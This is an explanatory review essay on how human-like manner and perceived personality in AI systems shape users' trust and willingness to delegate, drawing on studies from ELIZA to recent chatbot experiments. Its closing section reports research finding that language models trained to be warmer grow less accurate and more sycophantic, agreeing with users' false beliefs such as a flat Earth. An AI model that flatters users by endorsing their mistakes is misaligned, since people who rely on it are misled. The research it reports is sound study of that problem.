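# How Perceived Personality and Human-Likeness in AI Systems Shape Trust and Delegated Authority

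## What it means to see a personality in an AI system, to trust it and to give it authority

People describe AI systems much as they describe one another, calling a chatbot friendly or an assistant brilliant but scatterbrained. Such descriptions reflect anthropomorphism, the psychological term for attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Anthropomorphism matters because a system's perceived personality may change how much people trust it and what they let it do. Research on the subject goes back to the 1960s and draws on social psychology, engineering studies of automation and the study of how people use computers.

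Suppose Nadia manages rented flats for a small agency. For three months an AI assistant has drafted her replies to tenants, and she has read each draft before sending it. She would describe the assistant as polite and rather cautious. Now she has to decide whether to turn on a setting that lets it send replies without her reading them first.

Her description is a perceived personality, a set of stable traits that she believes the assistant has. She may be wrong. Three months of courteous drafts show that the assistant writes courteously, but not that it will be cautious when a tenant threatens to sue. Trust is her willingness to risk harm from the assistant because she expects it to act well. Reliance is what she does with its output. If she sends forty drafts a day after glancing at the opening line of each, she relies on the assistant heavily, even if she says she doesn't trust it. Delegated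 authority is the permission she gives the assistant. Here it is a setting that is on or off, though most real permissions come in degrees.

Nadia could like the assistant's manner and still refuse it the permission because she won't risk even one wrong figure in a rent demand. She could find it charmless but switch the setting on because it has made no mistakes since March. Or she could switch it on without much trust because she has two hundred emails and a sick child. So a finding about perceived personality doesn't by itself show what people will permit. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) list the competing meanings of "trust" among the field's persistent obstacles.

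### Why people see persons in machines

The best-known early case is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to reply to typed sentences. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked, hoping to dispel its magic. ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords and picked the one with the highest rank. A template attached to that keyword cut the sentence into parts, and a second rule joined some of the parts to a stock phrase. For example, in "It seems that you hate me", the template picks out "you", "me" and the words between them. The rule drops the opening words, keeps "hate", and produces "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure does not depend on what "hate" means, so a nonsense word would work as well. When the program found no keyword, it printed an empty remark such as "Please go on" or returned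 to something the user had typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

The script Weizenbaum discussed imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can pose as somebody who knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum attributes most of the program's apparent understanding to this assumption, because the user supplies the background knowledge and insight and then credits the program with them. The user will also explain away odd replies, until he has to make too many excuses and his whole picture of his conversation partner collapses.

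Some people who tried ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that his secretary typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room, even though she had watched him work on the program and knew that it was a machine. He
offered the story then as a sign of the program's success, but by 1976 it disturbed him. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he recalled how quickly and deeply people became involved with the program. Smithsonian magazine, in *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, quotes his statement that short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

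The evidence for such a strong reading is thin. The secretary may have wanted privacy from her employer, who was watching her type, rather than privacy with a machine. Weizenbaum also told newcomers to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to drop the role, so some of the intimacy came from his instructions. Even so, a person can know that something is a program and still treat it, in some respects, as a listener. Weizenbaum had already seen in 1966 why this might matter for authority. People were increasingly basing important decisions on computer output. If such a simple program could create an illusion of understanding, it could perhaps also create an illusion of sound judgement, and he saw "a certain danger" in that.

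Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford tested observations of this kind in experiments. Their approach, called "computers are social actors", is based on the premise that people unthinkingly apply to computers the social rules they have learned with other people, even though they know that computers have no feelings. In one experiment, a computer tutored and tested participants, who then rated its performance on either the same computer or a different one. Those who used the same computer gave it higher ratings, much as people are kinder about someone's work when speaking to that person than to someone else.

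In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) report an experiment with 48 people on dominant and submissive personalities. They found that a minimal set of cues was enough to give a computer a personality, and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human one. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people prefer partners who resemble them, but the small number of cues matters more for trust. If a few assertive sentences are enough to make a machine seem dominant, then its perceived personality may reflect only its wording and need not help anyone predict what it will do.

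Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attributed the participants' politeness to habit, which a few social cues set off before any belief comes into play. They rejected the idea that participants believed, at some level, that the computer was a kind of person. Their participants agreed that computers are not human and that nobody should treat them as if they were. If Nass and Moon are right, asking people whether a machine has feelings is a poor way to find out whether they will treat it socially. But habits change, and researchers who repeated early experiments of this kind about thirty years later found that people no longer responded to desktop computers in the old way, possibly because desktops had become so familiar. The results of the 1990s therefore need to be tested again before they are applied to today's chatbots.

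*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) names three causes that help explain when people treat machines socially. First, people know a great deal about being human and very little about being anything else, so they use what they know as a model for unfamiliar things. Second, they want to understand and predict what is around them, and human motives offer a convenient explanation for puzzling behaviour. Later experiments have tested this idea with unpredictable machines. Third, people want company, so those who lack it are readier to see a device as a companion. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* applies this theory to AI characters whose faces, speech and displays of emotion make the human model especially easy to use.

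All three causes could affect Nadia. The assistant writes "I", which brings the human model to mind. She needs to predict what it will do without her. She may also spend her days alone in an office. Her isolation would have nothing to do with the assistant, but it could make the same software seem more like a person to her than to a colleague who works around other people.

In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) distinguish human-like design from anthropomorphism. Human-like design refers to features of the system, such as a name, a voice or a pair of eyes on a robot's head, while anthropomorphism is an inference the observer makes. In their example, a robot moves away when somebody approaches. One onlooker thinks it is frightened, and another who sees the same movement thinks it is politely making way. What the robot does next may strengthen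 or undo these first impressions.

Researchers often conflate a robot's human-like features with the human qualities people attribute to it. For example, the Godspeed questionnaire, which researchers use to record impressions of a robot, has an anthropomorphism scale that mixes items about human-like looks with items about attributed qualities. When a study reports that people do better with a "human-like" robot, it can be hard to tell whether the features helped or what people read into them did. Developers who want to copy the result need to know which, because they control the features, but what people read into them depends partly on the people.

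### What people judge when they judge a system

People make more than one judgement when they see a person in a machine. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked people to compare the minds of a range of characters, including a robot, and found that the answers fell along two dimensions. Perceived agency is the belief that a thing can think, plan and act on its own. Perceived experience is the belief that it can feel things such as pain or fear. A thing can rank high on one and low on the other: most people would say that a chess program does something like planning but feels no pain, and that a newborn baby feels pain but cannot plan. In Nadia's case, agency makes the assistant attractive, since one that could not act on its own would be no use with the setting on, but that agency could also get her into trouble.

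Research on how people judge each other uses another pair of dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is whether someone means well, and competence is whether they can do what they set out to do. Everett and colleagues note that people form such judgements from very little information, often automatically, and that irrelevant features such as good looks can mislead them. People extend the same habits to AI systems. Competence differs from agency, because people can consider a pocket calculator competent at sums without thinking that it plans anything. Warmth also differs from experience, at least in principle, because a person can find an assistant well-meaning without thinking that it feels anything. It is less clear whether users keep warmth and experience apart when they aren't reflecting on the matter.

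The model of trust that most psychologists use draws on judgements of both kinds. Writing about trust within organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that the party will do a particular thing. They based this trust on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the easiest to apply to a machine, and here it includes whether the assistant can write a correct reply about a deposit. Benevolence is concern for the interests of the person who trusts. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person accepts, so Nadia might wonder whether the assistant would tell a tenant the truth when a small lie would please the tenant more.

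Some philosophers object that questions about a machine's benevolence make no sense. Trust, they argue, needs a partner who can act from goodwill or honour a commitment, so people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues don't try to refute this, but they distinguish whether an AI system could take part in a relationship of trust from whether people treat it as though it could. On the second question, they cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the number five". That seems enough to justify studying the attitude, though it leaves open whether the attitude is ever sensible.

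Everett and colleagues use a simpler division, between performance trust (whether the system will work) and moral trust (whether it is honest and keeps to moral norms). How much each counts depends on the system. In another preprint they describe, which covered 20 AI systems, views about performance predicted overall trust in Google Maps better than views about morality did, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones. An email assistant with permission to send probably falls between the two. Nadia will forgive a clumsy phrase, but an assistant that invents a repair appointment to calm an angry tenant fails on both performance and morality.

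The usual answer to how much trust is right comes from engineering research on automation. Lee and See (2004) held that trust should match what a machine can do, and trust that does so is called calibrated. Suppose the assistant gets repair appointments right almost every time but gets one reply in ten wrong when there is a dispute over money. Nadia's trust is calibrated if she leaves the appointments to it and reads every word about money. If she trusted it too little, she would spend her mornings checking harmless messages.

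Calibrating trust is hard because users can't see a system's reliability directly and have to infer it. Everett and colleagues stress that people may not trust a system that deserves it, or may trust one that doesn't, and that engineers can make a system safe and reliable but cannot program trust. For example, many developers hope that showing users how a system reaches its answers will make them trust it more, but the evidence is mixed.

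### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they agree with statements about a system. Everett and colleagues compare a dozen such rating scales, which have from 3 to 40 items and don't all measure the same thing. One 12-item scale for automation includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" but has no separate subscales, so a system seen as honest but unreliable could get a similar total to one seen as reliable but dishonest. A 16-item alternative can distinguish the two because it scores reliability and capability separately from sincerity and ethical conduct.

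A second approach puts money at stake. In the trust game, from experimental economics, one player receives a sum and may send some of it to another player, who then decides how much to return. The experimenter usually triples the amount sent. If the first player has 10 euros and sends 6, the second player receives 18. If he returns 9, she ends with 13. If he keeps everything, she is left with 4. The amount she sends measures her trust, and misrepresenting her trust would cost her money.

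Some researchers have used an AI system as the second player. Everett and colleagues observe that an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does. A human trustee is tempted to keep the money, and the game tests whether the first player thinks he will resist. When the trustee is a machine, a participant may send money because she guesses that a programmer told it to return half. That guess is reasonable, but it is about the programmer, so her decision may not measure trust in the machine.

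For advice there is a measure that needs no second player. A participant makes an estimate, sees the system's advice and then gives a final estimate. Researchers calculate how far she moved, as a share of the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Nadia expects 40 people at an open day for a new building. The assistant's forecast is 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 between her first estimate and the forecast, so her weight on advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the forecast, and 1 that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. When the two are close, a small change in the final estimate changes the weight a lot. If she had started at 58, raising her estimate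 by one visitor to 59 would have given a weight of 0.5.

A high weight on advice can make an estimate worse. If 42 people turn up, Nadia's first guess was off by 2 and her final one by 13. To tell whether reliance is calibrated, researchers also need the true answers and enough trials to include some bad advice. The weight depends on people's confidence in their own judgment as well as in the assistant's. Someone who knows nothing about open days may follow the forecast closely because she has no faith in her own guess, even if she thinks little of the assistant.

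People may report more or less trust in an AI system than their behaviour suggests. Everett and colleagues describe many studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but then did not use it, perhaps because the technology made them anxious or the risk seemed high. Evidence of the reverse is newer and more limited. In a preprint that compared several cultures, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements by a similar amount after advice from either. This finding deserves some caution because it comes from a preprint and because revising an opinion carries less risk than handing over money or access to a mailbox.

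The two measures disagree partly because a rating often covers a whole system, or even AI in general, while an act concerns one task on one occasion. In a survey of 48,340 people, cited by Everett and colleagues, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted it more in healthcare than in managing staff. A respondent's general rating would therefore be a poor guide to whether they would let an AI system sift job applications.

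Stakes and circumstances also affect whether people act on an AI system's output. Reporting high trust on a questionnaire carries no risk, but in the model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, the degree of risk helps determine whether a trusting attitude leads to a trusting act. A busy person may act on a machine's output without a settled view of it. Everett and colleagues report that people are more inclined to trust AI when a demanding task takes up their attention. They also warn policymakers not to treat use as evidence of public trust, because people may use a system without trusting it.

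People may also hand over a decision for reasons that have little to do with how good they think the system is. In one experiment the review describes, people were more likely to behave dishonestly in a die-rolling task when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. Everett and colleagues suggest that delegation may give people some distance from the act and a way to deny responsibility for it. Nadia could have a similar motive. If the assistant sends the email refusing to return a deposit, she need not feel that she wrote it, and a questionnaire about trust would not reveal that motive.

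## The case that a human-like manner earns useful trust

Some psychologists think a human-like manner can help people who trust a good system too little and so miss its benefits. They argue that a familiar social manner makes the system easier to understand and use.

Nicholas Epley, one of the psychologists behind the three-cause theory of anthropomorphism, has made this argument about self-driving cars. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, he says that designing the technology is less of a challenge for carmakers than getting people to use it and trust it with their lives. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, reports a similar reluctance in more ordinary settings, where customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones.

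### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) predicted that people would trust a machine more if it seemed to have a mind, and tested this in a driving simulator. They reasoned that someone who can think and plan seems better able to control what they do, which is why patients prefer a thoughtful doctor to a thoughtless one. Trust here means confidence that the machine will do its job, whatever the job is, so a military robot that seems to think should look more lethal than one that seems only to follow instructions.

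The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to three groups. The first group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter read them a script about its features and when to use them. The third had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a gender (female) and a recorded human voice, which delivered much the same script in the experimenter's place.

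After a drive of about six minutes, participants rated the car on scales from 0 to 10. To measure anthropomorphism, the researchers asked how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. On these questions, the ordinary car averaged 2.6, the nameless self-driving car 5.9 and Iris 7.3. Eight more questions covered trust, including how safe people would feel if they owned such a car and how willing they were to give up control to it.

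On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers had made the crash almost impossible to avoid and clearly the other driver's fault. They reasoned that people who trusted their car would stay calmer, so they recorded heart rates and had 42 students watch videos of the drivers and rate how startled they looked.

People in the Iris group stayed calmer than people with the nameless self-driving car, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and they blamed the car less for the crash. Both self-driving groups reported more trust than the people in the ordinary car, but the difference in reported trust between Iris and the nameless car was small enough to be chance. Waytz wrote in Slate (2014) that people trust a self-driving car more to operate competently when it has a name, a voice and a gender. In the comparison between the two self-driving cars,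 the evidence for that claim comes mainly from measurements of pulse and startle.

Bodily reactions are harder to fake than answers on a questionnaire, but it isn't clear that these measure trust. A friendly voice may soothe people in a crash whatever they think of the car's driving. The two reactions correlated only weakly (0.28), and neither measures how much of the driving people were willing to let the car do.

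Waytz and colleagues found that perceived anthropomorphism statistically accounted for the link between the type of car and trust. But two of their four questions about anthropomorphism asked how smart the car was and how well it could plan a route, and anyone who rates the car highly on those is already judging it competent. General Motors, which had an interest in the result, paid for part of the research.

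### Which features go with trust

The experiment gave Iris a name, gender and voice together, so it can't show which of them mattered. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) compared kinds of feature across 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust. Its abstract also reports a moderate positive correlation for movement, personality and voice individually, but not for appearance. Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate, which would mean that human-likeness accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in trust.

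The link was stronger for software agents than for physical robots, when people dealt with the agent remotely, and when the agent acted as a servant rather than a collaborator. It was also stronger outside organisations, although a human-like voice mattered more inside them. Nadia's assistant is software that works for her remotely, so by most of these measures its manner should matter a good deal. But she uses it at work, where the link was weaker, and it only writes, so it lacks the voice that would matter more there.

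Fan, Dai and Xu (2026), in *亲形式还是亲行为*, pooled 45 studies of consumers, with a total sample of 35,071, and separated how a system looks from how it behaves. Human-like behaviour, such as a style of speaking, did more for trust, perceived warmth and willingness to use the system, while human-like looks did more for pleasant feelings and perceived value. Consumers in Eastern cultures responded more to behaviour, and those in Western cultures more to looks. *From Tools to Agents*, a larger meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, lists anthropomorphism among the main characteristics that influence whether people accept AI, alongside capability, role and scope of expertise.

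Pooling many studies makes a correlation more certain but does not show what causes it. A human-like manner may lead people to trust a system, or people who already trust a system may come to see it as more human-like.

### How much personality helps

Researchers can change a language-model chatbot's personality by changing its instructions. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025), a Northeastern University study for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, used this method to compare different levels of personality. In the study, 150 people had ten minutes to plan a summer day in New York with a text chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot had low, medium or high levels of all five traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. When asked about cultural activities, the low version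 listed options such as a Broadway show, the medium version added some context and a measured invitation to continue, and the high version gushed about a cultural playground, according to the news site Infobae.

Participants rated the medium version above the low one on all six scales: intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, intention to adopt, trust and likeability. Trust averaged 5.30 out of 7 for the low version, 5.79 for the medium and 5.52 for the high. Rahman and Desai describe the overall pattern as an inverted U, with both extremes worse than the middle. But the medium version reliably beat the high one only on intelligence and likeability, and the difference in trust between them could easily be due to chance.

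Participants' comments suggest why the middle version did well. Some found the low version flat. One called the high version exhausting, "like a teenage cheerleader", and thought its manner made the AI less credible. Rahman and Desai point out that people who are outgoing, agreeable and emotionally stable usually make a good impression. If users judged chatbots as they judge people, the high version should have done best. The researchers conclude that users want a chatbot to be sociable but professional, and doubt the sincerity of one that goes further. Desai told reporters that people probably disliked seeing an obvious machine try hard to be human.

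A low score on these traits means that an assistant is careless, cold and anxious, among other things, not that it lacks a personality. The low version may have lost for the simpler reason that few people would choose to plan a trip with such an assistant. Yet 44 of its 50 users finished all seven planning steps, compared with 41 of 50 for the medium version and 45 of 50 for the high. The medium version seemed more intelligent, but it didn't help more people finish.

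Rahman and Desai also tested whether people respond better to a chatbot that resembles them. A questionnaire gave each participant a score from 1 to 5 on every trait, and the researchers scored the chatbot as 1, 3 or 5. They then calculated how well the two matched:

match = 1 − √(sum of the squared differences on the five traits) / √80

The largest possible difference is 4 points on each of the five traits, so the squared differences sum to at most 80. A match of 1 means identical and 0 means opposite. Suppose Nadia scores 4 on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and 3 on the other two. Her match is 1 − √3/√80, or about 0.81, with the medium version, 0.63 with the high version and 0.34 with the low version.

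People with a closer match gave higher ratings on all six scales, with a correlation of 0.29 for trust. This is hard to interpret because a person whose scores lie near the middle will match the medium version best, so a good match may largely reflect having used that version. In Nadia's figures, 77% of the people in the best-matched group had used it. Once Rahman and Desai allowed for which version each person had used, matching explained only a further 2.5% of the variation in trust. That result was borderline statistically significant, and matching added nothing reliable on the other five scales.

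Users can also set the personality themselves. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy, neuroticism and subservience. Each person talked to it about a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team at work. They set all the sliders before each conversation and could move one after every exchange.

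People's preferences depended on the task. Most settled on a thoughtful, engaging and helpful chatbot for the nightmare task, but chose a plainer helper for the team task. Several compared the chatbot to a close friend, and one said they could see it as a good buddy while always knowing it was a machine. This fits the idea that a social manner can make a system easier to deal with even when nobody mistakes it for a person.

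The evidence on trust is weaker. Participants' trust in AI in general averaged 3.57 before the study, and their trust in this chatbot averaged 3.85 afterwards. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the chatbot's usefulness and partly to its warmth. But the first score measures trust in AI in general rather than in this chatbot, and nobody used a chatbot with a fixed personality for comparison, so the sliders may not have caused the rise. A quarter of the participants said that moving the sliders made little difference.

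### From human-likeness to a sense of risk

Planning a day out carries little risk, and people might respond differently to a human-like manner when they could lose money. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied 1,256 people who asked a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. They separately varied the adviser's image (a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer), name ("David" or a bot number) and writing style (friendly or machine-like).

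Friendly writing made the adviser seem somewhat more human-like, the photograph had a smaller effect, and the name had none. If the same holds for cars, Iris's voice probably mattered more than the name. But none of the three features, alone or in combination, reliably changed how much people trusted the adviser. People who found the adviser more human-like tended to trust it more, but people who saw the same version could differ widely in how human-like they found it.

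Reani and colleagues distinguished cognitive trust, which concerns whether the adviser is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which concerns its warmth and goodwill. People who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more in both ways, but only cognitive trust went with seeing its recommendation as less risky. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.218 of a point more cognitive trust, and each point of cognitive trust went with 0.320 of a point less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.07, meaning that each extra point of human-likeness went with about 0.07 of a point less perceived risk through cognitive trust.

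Overall, however, people who found the adviser more human-like judged the investment slightly riskier. Affective trust did not reduce their sense of risk, and in some analyses it was associated with a slightly greater one. The researchers suggest that in finance an emotional tone may come across as a sales pitch rather than as evidence.

The link between perceived human-likeness and perceived risk depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among those who thought they knew little, the indirect effect through cognitive trust lowered perceived risk (−0.093), and no reliable direct effect offset it. Among those who thought they knew a lot, the indirect effect was smaller (−0.060), and a direct effect of 0.161 raised perceived risk. Perceived human-likeness was therefore associated with lower perceived risk mainly among the people least equipped to judge the advice.

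A nervous beginner who keeps all her savings in a current account may benefit from feeling less afraid of a sensible investment, but the same feeling would hurt her if the recommendation were poor. The experiment measured how risky people thought the advice was, not whether they were right.

### When more trust is useful

Much of this evidence consists of correlations and self-reports. Researchers can randomly assign people a friendly adviser, but they can't randomly assign how human-like it seems to them. Someone who likes the adviser might rate it as both more human-like and more competent, without either judgement causing the other. Participants also report trusting a travel planner or a financial chatbot without having given it their money or let it act for them.

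Defenders can partly answer this. Waytz and colleagues assigned the cars at random and found a difference in bodily reactions. Rahman and Desai also assigned the personalities at random, so the medium version's advantage over the low one is not just a correlation. These experiments make it plausible that manner can affect trust. In the much larger financial experiment, however, changing the adviser's manner changed how human-like it seemed but not how much people trusted it, which is a reason to doubt that the effect is dependable.

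It is harder to show that the extra trust is useful. Iris and the nameless car had the same self-driving features. If people trusted one more than the other, at least one group's trust did not match what the car could do. The name and voice helped only if people had trusted the nameless car too little. The simulated crash can't show whether they had, because almost nobody could have avoided it.

Defenders of a human-like manner can reply that people often start with too little trust. Huang and Li (2024), in *Trust dampening and trust promoting*, count both raising trust that is too low and lowering trust that is too high as calibration. If Nadia keeps checking the appointment messages only because the assistant seems cold and strange, a friendlier manner could bring her trust closer to what the assistant deserves. Such cases are plausibly common, given the negative reactions Miederer describes,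 although customers who dislike an automated agent may have good reasons.

Defenders of the view also do not recommend charm as a substitute for competence. Waytz and colleagues asked whether people would trust technology that was already competent. ISPR's *Cars Are Social Actors* (2014) gives Waytz's rule for designing robots as "machine enough to be flawless, mindful enough to be relatable". Flawlessness is a high standard for any system, and the case for making robots relatable depends on meeting it.

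Later researchers have proposed ways to tie manner to performance. Reani and colleagues suggest that an AI financial adviser should use friendly language only when it also gives its reasons and says how uncertain it is. They also suggest that it should be less warm with knowledgeable users and tell them more about its uncertainty. Rahman and Desai call personality matching a "trust slider" that could influence people without their noticing. They want users to be able to see and change the settings, and they suggest that designers may need to reduce matching in areas such as health and finance. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues also warn of misplaced trust and recommend making it obvious to users that they are dealing with a bot.

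These proposals are sensible, but they require more than a pleasant manner, and the studies behind them did not test whether they work. Nadia can safely leave appointments to her assistant, but not disputes over money. The assistant is equally courteous in both kinds of message, so she can't tell from its tone which ones to check.

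## The case that a human-like manner earns trust the system does not deserve

Critics of human-like design point out that developers can easily make a language model courteous. The model can give a wrong answer in as friendly a tone as a right one, so its friendliness is little evidence of accuracy. But people tend to relax and ask fewer questions in friendly company. They then trust the system more even though it is no more reliable, and they accept more of its mistakes.

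Suppose that 90% of the assistant's replies to tenants are correct and that all of them are courteous. A courteous reply then has the same 90% chance of being correct as any other. If the tone raises Nadia's confidence from 90% to 97%, she has no evidence for the extra seven percentage points. Courtesy would be evidence of correctness only if the assistant were more courteous when it was right.

A human-like tone affects people's trust in an assistant's answers whether or not they are right, though its defenders may be correct that people often start with too little trust. If Nadia has good reason to worry about deposits but not about appointments, a charming assistant may calm her about both. Critics still have to show that a pleasant manner makes people less cautious when a system is wrong.

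Good prose may have a similar effect. *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* (Bailey, 2025) argues that many readers take fluent, confident answers as a sign of truth, especially when the answers appear inside tools they already trust, such as an email program. Nadia reads the assistant's drafts in such a tool.

### A health assistant that gave false answers

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested the argument on 477 people with a health assistant that gave out misinformation. Most English-language coverage credits the experiment to Penn State, where Sundar works. A Turkish newspaper report, Sabah's *Yapay zekanın samimi tavrı tehlikeli olabilir! Yanlış sağlık bilgilerine güveni artırıyor* (2026), gives the assistant's name as Aida and credits the University of Georgia with leading the work.

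Some participants met a conversational Aida that made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, as a person would. Others got instant, impersonal replies. Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants could verify what Aida said. One group could not, another saw only a sign that verification was available, a third had to verify, and a fourth could choose whether to. This made eight groups of about 60 people each. The false information included the claim that ginger could outperform chemotherapy, Digital Trends reports.

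People trusted the conversational version more, even though it was spreading misinformation. Liao and Sundar explain this through the "negative machine heuristic", the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. Small talk and a good memory make that assumption harder to maintain, so users doubt the system less.

The belief that a machine can't detect emotions was never a very good reason for doubt, since detecting emotions has no bearing on whether ginger cures cancer. But it could still protect people, and Aida's manner weakened it without giving them a better reason.

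This explanation is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier conference abstract on the same 477 people, Liao and Sundar attributed the extra trust to a "social presence heuristic", roughly the sense of being with someone. The two explanations are compatible, since a person who feels accompanied may also stop thinking about the machine. The finding that people trusted the chattier assistant more is more certain than either explanation for it.

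People's trust barely changed when they were given a button to check the claims, probably because the button itself is no evidence that the claims are true or false. It might even reassure people, who could assume that a company wouldn't invite them to check answers that were likely to be wrong. People who did check found the false information less credible. When participants were free to choose, exactly half of them checked.

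People who choose to check may be more suspicious to begin with, so comparing them with people who don't would exaggerate the benefit of checking. Liao and Sundar made one group verify, which helps with that problem. But when the claims are false, any drop in credibility counts as an improvement. To learn whether checking makes people more discerning or just more doubtful, researchers need to test a system that is sometimes right.

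### People who could check the answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was either warm or neutral. The chatbot's answer appeared on the page automatically, and for each participant it was right on three questions and wrong on three. One question was which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. Participants could look things up anywhere they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited, so the researchers did not rely on people's memories of what they had checked.

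When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. This result is closer to what critics of human-like design fear than a high trust questionnaire score would be, because participants adopted a wrong answer as their own.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that a warm style left people less certain when the chatbot's answer was wrong, and so readier to go along with it. Warmth doesn't seem to have worked mainly by discouraging people from checking. Whether they checked depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots. Some participants verified everything, wrongly assuming the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never saw a reason to question it.

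*Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), separates three things that researchers often treat as one: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and using it in a decision. A pleasant manner could affect any of them. Liao and Sundar's explanation concerns suspicion, while the effect in the multiple-choice experiment appeared in what people used.

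Participants who checked with another AI source tended to answer more accurately, but those who checked with ordinary web search did not. This is a correlation, and people who ask a second chatbot may differ in other ways. Even so, it complicates the advice to verify, because the value of a check depends on the source and on how well the person interprets it.

Participants had little at stake, since they earned £0.10 for each question they answered and few people care much about questions such as whether dolphins or elephants came first. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment on a more serious subject, in which Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was objectively worse.

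### When warmth makes the answers worse

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that making a language model warmer can also make it less accurate (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). A friendlier system may therefore deserve less trust than a blunt one. Their Nature article, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, revises their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

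The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and reassurance, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Human raters found the retrained models warmer.

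Each model then answered questions with right or wrong answers on medicine, trivia, popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. After warmth training, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Allowing for differences between models and tasks, the average rise was 7.43 points.

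The average rise of 7.43 points on plain questions is smaller than the figures in the headlines. The article's summary gives rises of 10 to 30 points, and in Oxford's announcement Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe warm chatbots as up to 30% less accurate. The average on plain questions is a better guide to the ordinary case. If a model's error rate is 10%, adding 7.43 points raises it to about 17%. The model makes roughly three-quarters more mistakes, but its accuracy falls only from 90% to about 83%.

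The researchers also added a sentence to each question to express a mood, a relationship with the model or the importance of the answer. Warm models had higher error rates than the originals, and the gap widened to 11.9 points when the added sentence expressed sadness. It shrank to 5.24 points when the sentence expressed admiration or deference towards the model. Anger and happiness made no reliable difference.

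Ibrahim and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever the user believes. They added a mistaken belief to each question, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. Both kinds of model then made more errors, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. In their illustration, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. If Nadia wrote that she had had a dreadful week and that a tenant surely owed her for the carpet, a warmer assistant would be more likely to tell her that she is right.

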